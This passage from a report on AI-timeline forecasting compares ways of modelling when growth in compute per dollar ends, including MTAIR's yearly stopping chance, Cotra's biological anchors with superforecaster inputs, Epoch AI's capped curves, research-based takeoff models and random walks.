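The delay formula shows when the view in the example is consistent. Without a stop, HLMI arrives 14 years after 2021. If compute per dollar stops growing in 2030, the delay is 15 years only if hardware supplies 75% of the growth in effective compute. If compute per dollar instead keeps growing at a fifth of its former rate, hardware has to supply 94% for the same delay (own arithmetic). Anyone who expects substantial progress in algorithms or growth in spending therefore cannot consistently hold this view.

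The exact year still matters to forecasters who think hardware is the bottleneck, as the reply to that comment argued. Suppose compute per dollar supplies 86% of growth, and its own growth slows to a fifth of its former rate when Moore's law ends. Each year earlier that Moore's law ends then delays HLMI by 2.2 years. If compute per dollar supplies 14% instead, the delay is six to seven weeks (own arithmetic).

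### Other people's inputs in Cotra's model

The clearest published test of different hardware forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's biological-anchors model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' answers into that model and left her estimate of required compute unchanged. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three key questions.

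| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

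The superforecasters' median answers move the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. The next table gives the model's probability that the required compute is affordable by each date. The "most aggressive" and "most conservative" rows use the ends of the superforecasters' ranges for all the inputs at once.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
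| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hardware explains only part of the forty-year shift. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* identifies the growth of spending as the largest influence, and a rough calculation supports this. Cotra's hardware inputs imply about 68 times as much compute per dollar by 2050 as the superforecasters' do. She also expects a project to be willing to spend about $100 billion by 2040, while the superforecasters' answers imply about $300 million in 2050, so the gap in spending by 2050 is at least 330-fold (own arithmetic).

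At the superforecasters' growth rates, making up the 68-fold hardware gap would take about six years if algorithms kept improving and about 17 if they did not. That is a reasonable range for the part of the shift due to hardware alone, though it is this report's own arithmetic and not the result of rerunning Cotra's model.

Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The superforecasters predicted the retail price of a widely used processor, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she puts at a factor of two or three, and for improvements specific to machine learning. The longer-term disagreement seems to be mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing will make compute much cheaper.

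The superforecasters' hardware forecasts were also inaccurate, and by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of compute per dollar was already outside the forecasters' 90% confidence interval for 2024. One team admitted in its written summary that five of its eight members had used faulty data, and some participants predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. These errors make the 2090 date a weak forecast, but the exercise still shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs.

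Algorithmic progress had surprisingly little effect in the same exercise. Lengthening the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years did not significantly change the results, although at constant rates this would leave algorithms about 85 times less efficient after 25 years (own arithmetic). This is probably because Cotra limits how much algorithms can improve, particularly where she thinks the compute requirement is already low. Once algorithms reach that limit, hardware and spending determine the date.

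In 2022 Cotra moved her median date to 2040. She also noted that newer chips offered two to three times more performance per dollar than her 2020 reference chip, that large companies paid two to three times less, and that developers used about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. These corrections raise compute per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13.5. At the growth rates in her model, they bring the forecast date forward by about two to three and a half years (own arithmetic). A large error in the current price of compute therefore changes the forecast date less than a moderate error in how long the price keeps falling.

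With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The direct question set a demanding test, defining transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, but they also gave only a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070. Most of their scepticism must therefore come from something other than the price of compute.

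### Uncertainty that widens both tails and uncertainty that widens one

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett objects that Cotra uses a single figure for each of hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. Her distribution for required compute gives non-negligible probability to amounts from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, but her final probabilities leave out uncertainty about how quickly developers can reach those amounts. Barnett notes that she tested other values and made modest claims for the model.

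Barnett also gives an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic, and expects the price of compute to halve every three to four years or more slowly. Since 2023, compute per dollar for AI chips has grown about 49% a year in Epoch AI's data, faster than the 32% implied by Cotra's halving time or the 19% to 26% implied by Barnett's (own arithmetic). But Barnett's forecast covers decades, and three years of data can't show whether it is right.

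The criticism matters most for claims about the end of the century. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, concluded from Cotra's report that the required compute will probably become affordable this century, even if estimates of it are very high. Barnett replies that this conclusion follows mainly from assuming fast hardware progress. Over fifty years, compute per dollar rises about a million-fold if the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, but only about 20,000-fold if it halves every 3.5 years (own arithmetic). Both figures assume that growth lasts fifty years, which has only a 30% chance under the distribution for p suggested earlier.

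According to a comment on Barnett's post, more uncertainty would raise the probability of early dates as well as late ones. This is true of uncertainty about the growth rate, r. If HLMI needs 1,000 times more effective compute and algorithms improve by 20% a year, the date is 22.5 years away when r is 10%, 17.5 when it is 20% and 14.6 when it is 30% (own arithmetic).

MTAIR's two limits can only delay HLMI. Adding them to a model with a fixed growth rate widens the late tail of the forecast and leaves the early tail unchanged. To represent uncertainty about hardware fairly, a modeller has to vary the growth rate r as well as the yearly chance of stopping p and the physical ceiling K. Otherwise, making the model more realistic about stops will also make its forecast dates systematically later.

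### A slowdown caused by factory costs

Barnett's readers also discussed the rising cost of chip factories as a reason to expect a slowdown. According to Rock's law, the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. A commenter who works in the industry noted that TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and began operating in 2020, when annual world output was about $85 trillion. If the economy doubles about every 24 years, a single factory would cost as much as a year's world output by about 2080.

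The trend would have to end long before that. A factory would cost 1% of world output by about 2047, or by about 2060 at the slower rate the commenter cites for 2001 to 2014, with costs doubling every 5.5 years (own arithmetic). The commenter estimates that the trend would have to slow by a factor of about six to keep factory spending at a constant share of the economy. If rising factory spending has driven the fall in compute prices, a halving time of 3.5 years would lengthen to about twenty years.

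Another reader objected that expensive factories also make more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly stable. Manufacturers might accept smaller, less productive factories when capital becomes scarce. The commenter answered that this would be inefficient because of economies of scale: a factory built for a fiftieth of the price would produce much less than a fiftieth of the output. The argument is plausible, but the dates depend on extending two exponential trends for decades.

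If the price of compute halves every twenty years, compute per dollar still grows by 3.5% a year, whereas MTAIR's permanent stop sets that growth to zero. This assumption distorts the forecast date only slightly when algorithms are improving, and most when progress depends most on hardware. If hardware progress slows to 3.5% a year in year 10 and algorithms improve by 20% a year, the requirement in the example is met in 21 years, compared with 23 after a complete stop. If algorithms do not improve, it is met in 82 years, compared with 167 after a complete stop (own arithmetic).

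### Near and distant forecasts

Forecasts of widespread automation within a few years hardly depend on either limit. Suppose someone in 2026 expects HLMI in 2030 and thinks compute per dollar supplies 14% of growth in effective compute. If compute per dollar stopped growing immediately, the date would move back by about eight months, provided algorithms kept improving. In MTAIR, the yearly chance of stopping has no effect on this forecast if Moore's law lasts until 2030, and no plausible ceiling is close enough to change it.

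A forecast of 2050 leaves much more time for growth in compute per dollar to stop. If Moore's law ends in 2030, the chance that post-Moore growth stops by 2050 is 18% when p, the yearly chance of stopping, is 1%, 46% when it is 3% and 71% when it is 6%. If growth in compute per dollar stops in 2036, the forecast date moves to 2052, 2062 or 2136, depending on whether compute per dollar accounts for 14%, 46% or 86% of total growth (own arithmetic). If the 2050 forecast already allows for a hardware slowdown, adding this delay would count the slowdown twice.

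The limits can still affect the late tail of a forecast with an early median. Someone may expect HLMI by 2030 but give a 20% chance that it arrives after 2050, because current methods might fail or the compute requirement might be much higher than expected. In those cases, the spending boom has probably ended, algorithms may be improving slowly, and compute per dollar accounts for a larger share of further progress. The yearly chance of stopping then helps determine whether HLMI arrives in the 2060s or not this century.

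*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that even the superforecasters' pessimistic inputs, which give a late median, are consistent with very short timelines if the compute requirement is low. Cotra's model is very sensitive to that requirement, and she spent most of her effort on it.

### Testing one parameter at a time

The next table shows the simplest sensitivity test, which changes one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. In the baseline, HLMI needs 1,000 times more effective compute, r is 20%, budgets grow by 3%, algorithms improve by 20% and p is 3%. Years count from the start of post-Moore growth, and the 90th percentile is the time by which 90% of runs have met the requirement (own arithmetic).

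| Change from the baseline | Median years | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.5 | 30 |
| p = 1% | 17.5 | 24 |
| p = 6% | 23 | 31 |
| r = 10% | 22.5 | 31 |
| r = 30% | 14.6 | 28 |
| K = 100 or 100,000 | 17.5 | 30 |
| No improvement in algorithms | 93 | 212 |
| Algorithms improve twofold a year | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Requirement of 100 times | 11.7 | 19 |
| Requirement of 100,000 times | 35 | 51 |

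Neither ceiling has any effect in this example, and p mainly affects the later date. Algorithmic progress and the compute requirement affect the dates most. The ranges for these two inputs are wide, but people also disagree widely about their values.

This kind of test changes one input at a time, so it can miss interactions. At the baseline, raising p from 1% to 6% moves the median by about five years. If algorithms do not improve, the same change moves it from 33 years to 165 (own arithmetic). The table therefore greatly understates how much p matters if algorithms stall.

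### Rank correlation and shares of variance

Monte Carlo simulation can vary all the inputs at once. A rank correlation then measures how closely the order of the runs by one input matches their order by forecast date. A value near 1 or −1 means that the input largely determines which runs give early dates, and a value near 0 means that raising the input doesn't consistently move the date earlier or later.

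Ranks are convenient here because a date thousands of years away counts only as later than the others, and runs in which HLMI never arrives can share last place. But a rank correlation combines all the runs, and in 59% of those at the baseline (own arithmetic), effective compute reaches the requirement before growth stops, so the stop has no effect on the date. The correlation can therefore be weak even if the stop causes nearly all the very late dates.

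Another method divides the variance of the output among the inputs. The share due to one input alone is the variance of the average output across that input's values, divided by the total variance. The remaining variance comes from interactions between inputs.

In an example with four equally likely futures, algorithms either improve threefold a year or not at all, and compute per dollar either stops growing immediately or never stops. With the usual 1,000-fold requirement and improving algorithms, the forecast date is 5.3 years away if compute per dollar keeps growing and 6.1 years away if it stops. Without algorithmic improvement, the dates are 33 and 234 years away. The table gives the shares of variance for several ways of measuring the result (own arithmetic).

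| Output | Algorithms | Hardware stop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until the requirement is met | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Logarithm of the years | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Whether it is met within 10 years | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Whether it is met within 50 years | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The hardware stop accounts for between none and a third of the variance, depending on the row, although every row uses the same futures. A claim that hardware explains a certain share of the uncertainty about HLMI therefore means little without a stated output and time horizon. For most purposes, the best output is whether HLMI arrives by a given year, because it is well defined even when some runs never reach the requirement.

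The modeller should also separate the effect of p, the yearly chance that growth stops, from the effect of the year in which growth happens to stop. Even if p is known to be exactly 3%, the stopping year varies by decades from run to run. Experts could narrow the range for p by studying the evidence, but that would not remove this randomness.

### Forecasts with two peaks

When compute per dollar supplies most of the growth, the simulated dates split into two groups. In the example without algorithmic progress, with p at 3%, growth lasts long enough in 37% of runs for the requirement to be met after 33 years. In the other runs, the requirement is met between 33 and 234 years, with somewhat more dates towards the later end because growth is more likely to stop early than late.

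The average across these runs is 106 years, but only about 5% of runs fall within ten years of it (own arithmetic), so it is not a typical forecast. If the budget also stops growing in some runs and the requirement is never met, there is no finite average.

The median is safer, but it can change abruptly. It is 33 years for any p up to about 2.1%, because at least half of the runs then meet the requirement before growth stops. At 3%, it is 93 years (own arithmetic). Two experts could therefore report medians 60 years apart when their estimates of p differ by one percentage point and they agree on nearly everything else.

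MTAIR can produce further peaks because it combines several forecasting methods. If each run picks one method at random, some runs use a method that responds strongly to a hardware stop and others use one that is unaffected by it. A curve of the probability that HLMI has arrived by each year shows these groups as a steep early rise followed by a long, nearly flat stretch. Plotting the runs in which growth stopped before the requirement was met separately from the others also helps, because readers can then apply their own estimate of p to the two curves.

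## Other ways to model the end of growth

In many runs under MTAIR's rule, compute per dollar stops rising long before it nears any physical limit. Most other models make this rare or impossible. Some use a curve that levels off towards a cap, others make growth depend on research, and one reduces the question to a single probability.

### Asking when growth will end

The simplest alternative, which predates MTAIR, is to ask people for a probability distribution for how long Moore's law will continue. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced a web application, The Uncertain Future, that did this. Users entered their answer on a graph or adopted an expert's view from a list. The application combined this answer with others, such as how much computation it takes to model a brain, to forecast when human-level AI would arrive.

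A distribution of end dates implies a chance of stopping in each year. If F(t) is the probability that growth has ended by year t, then:

chance of stopping in year t = (F(t) − F(t − 1)) / (1 − F(t − 1))

MTAIR's rule is the special case in which this chance is the same every year. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that growth ends within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40. The implied yearly chance averages 2.1% in the first five years, 3.8% in the next fifteen and 7.7% in the last twenty. A constant chance of 3.4% has the same median, but it gives a 16% chance that growth ends within 5 years and only 75% within 40 (own arithmetic). A chance that varies by year lets an expert express the view that transistors will reach their limit around a particular date, which a constant p does not allow.

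A forecaster could instead give a distribution for the level at which growth ends. This suits someone who reasons from physical limits, but the level has to be consistent with their estimates of the growth rate and how long growth lasts. Growth of 20% a year for 20 years produces a 38-fold rise (own arithmetic), so an expert who gives those two figures as medians and also expects a 1,000-fold rise has contradicted themselves.

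The Uncertain Future also separated causes that MTAIR's yearly chance can combine. Its start page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, lists one set of questions about business as usual, another about nuclear war and other catastrophes, and a third about ways of boosting human brains that might speed up research. A user worried about war could account for it once, without also predicting an earlier end to Moore's law.

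The application also used a more flexible mathematical model, a continuous-time Bayesian network, in which each variable can change at any moment with a chance that depends on the current state of other variables. Such a network can contain loops, so it could in principle let AI progress and hardware progress affect each other. However, Rayhawk and colleagues fixed one simplified structure for their application and left most such extensions for later.

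### Curves that bend towards a cap

Cotra's 2020 model uses logistic curves for hardware prices, spending and algorithms. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and then flattens. For compute per dollar, starting at 1 and approaching a ceiling K, the standard form is:

L(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−gt)), where g = ln(1 + r)

According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after rising about a million-fold by 2100. It had risen by twice as many orders of magnitude in the previous sixty years. She said this forecast was probably the least informed part of her model.

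Her supporting argument covers only about the first twenty years. She multiplies a threefold gain from better transistors by a sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning and an eightfold fall in prices, which she expects once designs stop changing. This gives a 144-fold rise, compared with 256-fold from doubling every 2.5 years over the same period (own arithmetic). For the remaining three to four orders of magnitude, she relies on a general expectation that hardware will keep improving.

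Cotra caps compute per dollar at 10^24 FLOP. With electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that is about 100 times the central estimate of the limit for conventional 16-bit chips, even if the chips were free. It is about a twelfth of the central estimate of the ceiling at Landauer's limit (own arithmetic). Her curve therefore assumes that a successor to conventional chips will work, or that developers can use much lower precision.

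Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 uses a different function to limit growth:

κ(v, l) = l(1 − e^(−v/l))

Here v is the value under unlimited growth, and l is the limit. When the limit is high, this is almost identical to the smooth transformation that Taleb and Cirillo proposed.

The model applies this function to spending and algorithms. The limit on spending is a share of world output, so it rises as the economy grows. The limit on algorithmic progress varies from run to run. Its median is a gain of about 160,000-fold, and it has a 10% chance of being below about 180-fold (own arithmetic from the published distribution).

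For hardware, the model instead multiplies Epoch AI's earlier projection of GPU speed, in which transistors eventually stop shrinking, by a gain from specialisation. At the median rate, this gain grows by 26% a year and takes about 24 years to reach its 250-fold limit (own arithmetic). Epoch AI bases the limit partly on Google's first AI chip, which was on average 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of its time.

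The published formula for hardware doesn't match its description. The text and a footnote both describe 250 as a cap, and *Now THIS is forecasting*, an outside explanation of the model by Convergence Analysis, also describes gains that accrue up to a limit. But the formula takes the larger of the growing gain and 250, while a cap requires the smaller. As printed, it would give every chip a 250-fold gain immediately and later let the gain rise without limit.

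Epoch AI's figure for compute per dollar in 2023 suggests that the mistake is only in the printed formula. A $5,000 GPU that delivers 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar over three years must run at about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second (own arithmetic), which is realistic for a GPU of the time without an extra 250-fold gain.

Under the hardware rule, compute can also get cheaper after chips stop improving, because buyers keep each GPU for longer. The model assumes that they keep it for 1.2/(0.1 + growth rate) years. This is three years when speed rises by 30% a year and twelve years when it does not rise, so the same purchase price pays for four times as much computation. MTAIR's plateau excludes this gain unless the modeller adds it to the final level.

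### The same case with a smooth cap

To show the difference between a ceiling and a yearly chance of stopping, the table starts both from growth of 20% a year. The ceiling is 100,000 times the starting level. In the last two columns, growth also has a 5% chance of stopping each year (own arithmetic).

| Years | Epoch AI's function | Logistic curve | Median with 5% yearly chance | Runs with no random stop before the ceiling |
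|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 60% |
| 30 | 237 | 237 | 12 | 21% |
| 50 | 8,700 | 8,300 | 12 | 7.7% |
| 70 | 97,000 | 78,000 | 12 | 3.9% |
| 90 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 12 | 3.9% |

With either smooth curve, every run approaches the ceiling. With both, growth is still close to 20% a year when compute per dollar reaches a tenth of K, about 51 years after the start. Epoch AI's function then takes another 17 years to reach 90% of K, and the logistic curve takes another 24 (own arithmetic).

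With a yearly chance of stopping, compute per dollar rises less than tenfold in 48% of runs, an outcome that is impossible under either smooth curve at these parameter values. Only 3.9% of runs reach the ceiling.

A smooth cap can allow early stagnation if the ceiling is uncertain and may be low. MTAIR's random stop is equivalent to giving each run its own ceiling, where the probability that the ceiling is at least m times the starting level is m^(−0.28). Epoch AI's function would give the same final levels with those ceilings, but growth would slow down before stopping.

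How often growth stops early therefore depends more on the distribution of ceilings than on the shape of the curve. Epoch AI's distribution for algorithms gives only a 0.6% chance that the total gain is less than tenfold (own arithmetic). A modeller who used a similar distribution for hardware would implicitly assume that early stagnation is very unlikely.

### Growth that depends on research

Epoch AI describes its Direct Approach model as extrapolative because it extends past trends without modelling their economic causes. Models that include those causes can give different results, and Epoch AI notes that extrapolative models may overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

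Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* models the causes of growth in compute per dollar and of its end. Davidson asks how quickly AI will go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. His model divides software and hardware research into tasks, and total research effort rises as AI takes over more of them. Further progress requires increasing effort, and physical limits eventually stop hardware from improving.

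Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous. A simplified version for compute per dollar, L, is:

growth rate of L = c × R / L^β

R is research effort, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that each doubling of transistor density takes about 16% more effort than the last, which implies a β of about 0.21. Fuller versions allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, and either cap L or reduce its growth rate as it nears a ceiling.

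With β at 0.21, research effort has to rise by about 3.9% a year to keep compute per dollar growing at 20%. If effort instead stays constant from the start, growth slows gradually, and its rate halves after 26 years. After fifty years, compute per dollar has risen 165-fold and is still growing by 6.5% a year (own arithmetic).

MTAIR's rule cannot produce this gradual decline or represent the opposite case, in which AI greatly increases research effort. Suppose AI raises effort tenfold at the start and keeps it there, and improvements come ten times as fast as a result. Compute per dollar would then reach 100,000 times its starting level in 26 years, instead of 264 years without the increase (own arithmetic). Real chip research probably cannot speed up this much, because experiments and new factories take time.

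A research-based model also has more inputs for forecasters to get wrong. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users run Davidson's model with random inputs and examine which ones matter most. The accompanying code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, has three settings for each input, representing the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and lets users adjust the correlations between inputs. Users of MTAIR's hardware rule have less uncertainty to specify.

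New data have already changed the results substantially. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an update posted on the forum LessWrong, raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year and added estimates of how much research AI could already automate. The model then predicted full economic automation around 2030. The original equations could produce both forecasts, so including research in a model is not enough to produce a reliable date.

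Strong demand for AI chips could push their prices back up, so more research could lower the cost of making a chip without immediately lowering what buyers pay. Davidson notes this effect of demand but does not analyse how large it might be.

### Limits on the quantity of compute

A shortage of chips or electricity may prevent a developer from buying as much compute as its budget would allow. MTAIR divides the budget by the cost of compute and sets no separate limit on supply.

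The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, allows for this kind of slowdown. It extrapolates the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and adjusts it for changes in research inputs, including compute. The team expects growth in those inputs to slow at some point, and sees a significant chance that it will slow soon because of limits on chip production, investment, energy or recruitment.

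In general form, a model that takes compute as an input follows this rule:

compute next year = compute this year × (1 + growth in that year)

A modeller can set the growth in compute for each year, and lower it without assuming that compute per dollar has stopped rising. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If supply limits cut this to twofold a year, three years of growth would give 8 times as much compute instead of 125 times (own arithmetic). Chip prices might keep falling during those years, or rise because of the shortage.

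This rule suits short forecasts, for which analysts can count planned factories and data centres. It is less useful for the second half of the century, because applying it then means guessing growth for each of many years. The slowdown is no less important under this rule, since in some of the AI Futures team's simulations, compute must increase further before AI can reach superintelligence.

The model does not include the automation of hardware research or chip production, which Lifland considers a reason to expect faster progress than it predicts. The model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of AI fully automating coding. Lifland raises this to 60%, a personal judgement based partly on those omissions.

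### One probability for one date

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders avoid modelling hardware year by year in their final calculation. They multiply ten conditional probabilities, each for an event that they consider necessary by 2043. Two of them concern the cost and supply of compute:

- a 16% chance that running AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human;
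- a 46% chance that manufacturers and power companies expand production enough.

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. If the two hardware conditions were certain, the result would be 5.4% (own arithmetic), so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would still think transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely.

The 16% figure depends on both the price of compute and the amount that AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a human brain. They expect hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient within fifteen years. AGI would then match human costs only if it needed at most about a thousandth of the brain's computation.

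They also give an 80% chance that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the brain's computation. If this requirement has a lognormal distribution, the chance that it is low enough is 17%, close to their estimate. The same calculation gives 5% with no further hardware improvement and 37% with a 10,000-fold improvement (own arithmetic). The single probability therefore allows for stagnation, but only as part of a judgement about total progress by 2043.

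The probability of reaching a target by one date is a poor guide to the probability for other dates. Suppose compute per dollar must rise 20-fold within twenty years. Growth of 20% a year with a 5% yearly chance of stopping achieves this in 43% of runs, and so does growth of 30% with a 7.1% chance. But after twelve years, none of the slower-growing runs have reached the target, while 43% of the faster-growing ones have (own arithmetic).

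Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. A commenter on the forum version of the essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, criticised it as unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it requires too many separate things to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection. They reply that their steps do not assume a particular kind of algorithm or hardware requirement, and that each probability assumes success at the earlier steps. For example, they expect chip factories to be built much faster in a world on track for AGI. Their reply is reasonable, but readers cannot easily check whether people can estimate ten such conditional probabilities without being too pessimistic about some.

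### Growth that varies but never ends

Applied to compute per dollar, the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond fitted to technology costs is:

ln L(t + 1) = ln L(t) + μ + σε

The drift μ is average growth on a logarithmic scale, σ is the typical size of the yearly shocks, and ε is a random number drawn anew each year with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Compute per dollar can fall under this rule, unlike under MTAIR's, for example when a shortage makes chips more expensive.

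Suppose the drift corresponds to 20% growth a year and σ is 0.2. After fifty years, median compute per dollar is 9,100 times its starting level, and 90% of runs are between 900 and 93,000 times that level. The chance that compute per dollar has risen less than tenfold is below one in a million (own arithmetic).

Over such a long period, uncertainty about the drift matters more than the yearly shocks. If the drift has a standard deviation of 0.05, the 90% range widens to between 80 and one million times the starting level. The chance of less than a tenfold rise is then about 1% (own arithmetic), still far below the 48% with a 5% yearly chance of stopping.

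A random walk is easier to defend for a ten-year forecast, because forecasters can estimate its drift and shocks from past prices. A century-long forecast also needs a physical ceiling, and the model's low chance of stagnation then depends on assuming that the process behind past growth will continue.

### Should spending affect the chance of stopping?

The most serious objection to MTAIR's yearly chance of stopping, p, is that it doesn't depend on spending. It stays the same if AI begins to design better chips, if investors pay for ten times as much chip research, or if chip sales collapse and companies close their laboratories.

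MTAIR can represent some of this through other inputs. The team lists hardware improvements led by early AI as a possible source of post-Moore growth, so a modeller could use a higher growth rate or a lower p from the start. But each run keeps those values throughout, so the model cannot lower p in the year when AI becomes useful to chip designers, or lower it only in runs where that happens.

How damaging this is depends on how much AI can help. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will speed up hardware rapidly, especially because semiconductor physics limits energy efficiency. Lifland expects hardware research and production to take longer to respond than software, but thinks even a year of automation might make a substantial difference. Neither view is based on a direct test of AI's effect on compute per dollar.

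The case for the yearly chance is that it is simple to ask about and covers failures that nobody can identify in advance. An expert needs to give only one probability, or a distribution for it. A research-based model requires forecasts of research effort, how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much AI contributes, and it may still omit a war, a failed successor to silicon or a sudden withdrawal of investment. More research would make only some of these stops less likely.

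A compromise is to let the chance of stopping fall as research rises:

chance in year t = initial chance × (initial research / research in year t)^θ

If θ is 0, research has no effect and the rule is the same as MTAIR's. With θ at 0.5, research doubling every ten years and an initial chance of 5%, the yearly chance of stopping falls to 2.5% after twenty years. Growth then has about a 30% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 8% when the yearly chance stays at 5% (own arithmetic). There is also about a 23% chance that the yearly chance never ends growth, so the physical ceiling becomes more important.

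If research depends on what AI could do the year before, this rule can represent the feedback without a circular calculation. However, θ is hard to estimate, and no study cited here measures it. Growth in research might make funding shocks less likely without affecting the risk of a technological dead end, so a modeller could split p into two parts and apply the formula only to stops caused by a lack of research or investment.

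### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule has little effect on the median during the first decade of post-Moore growth. In the example with 20% growth, the two smooth curves, the yearly chance of stopping and the random walk all give a rise of about sixfold after ten years. Even the research-based model with constant effort gives 4.7-fold (own arithmetic). Over such a short period, checking whether suppliers can make enough chips is usually more useful than refining the stopping rule.

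The rules' forecasts diverge over the following decades. MTAIR's yearly chance suits a forecaster who thinks growth could end for many reasons but has no strong view about when. A distribution of end dates is better for an expert with a specific date in mind. A forecast that depends on AI speeding up chip research, or on whether governments increase funding, requires a model that includes research.

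A smooth cap is most useful when the physical limit is well understood and there is good reason to think technology will get close to it. For the price of compute late in the century, it is more realistic than an abrupt stop, provided that the distribution of ceilings allows for progress ending before it reaches the physical limit. A single probability is enough when a decision depends on one threshold and one date, but its author should still state how much hardware progress it assumes.

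Modellers can also combine rules. A random walk can set the yearly changes while growth continues, a separate chance of stopping can end growth, and a smooth cap can slow it near the physical limit. The chance of stopping then has to exclude slowdowns that the random walk or the cap already produces.
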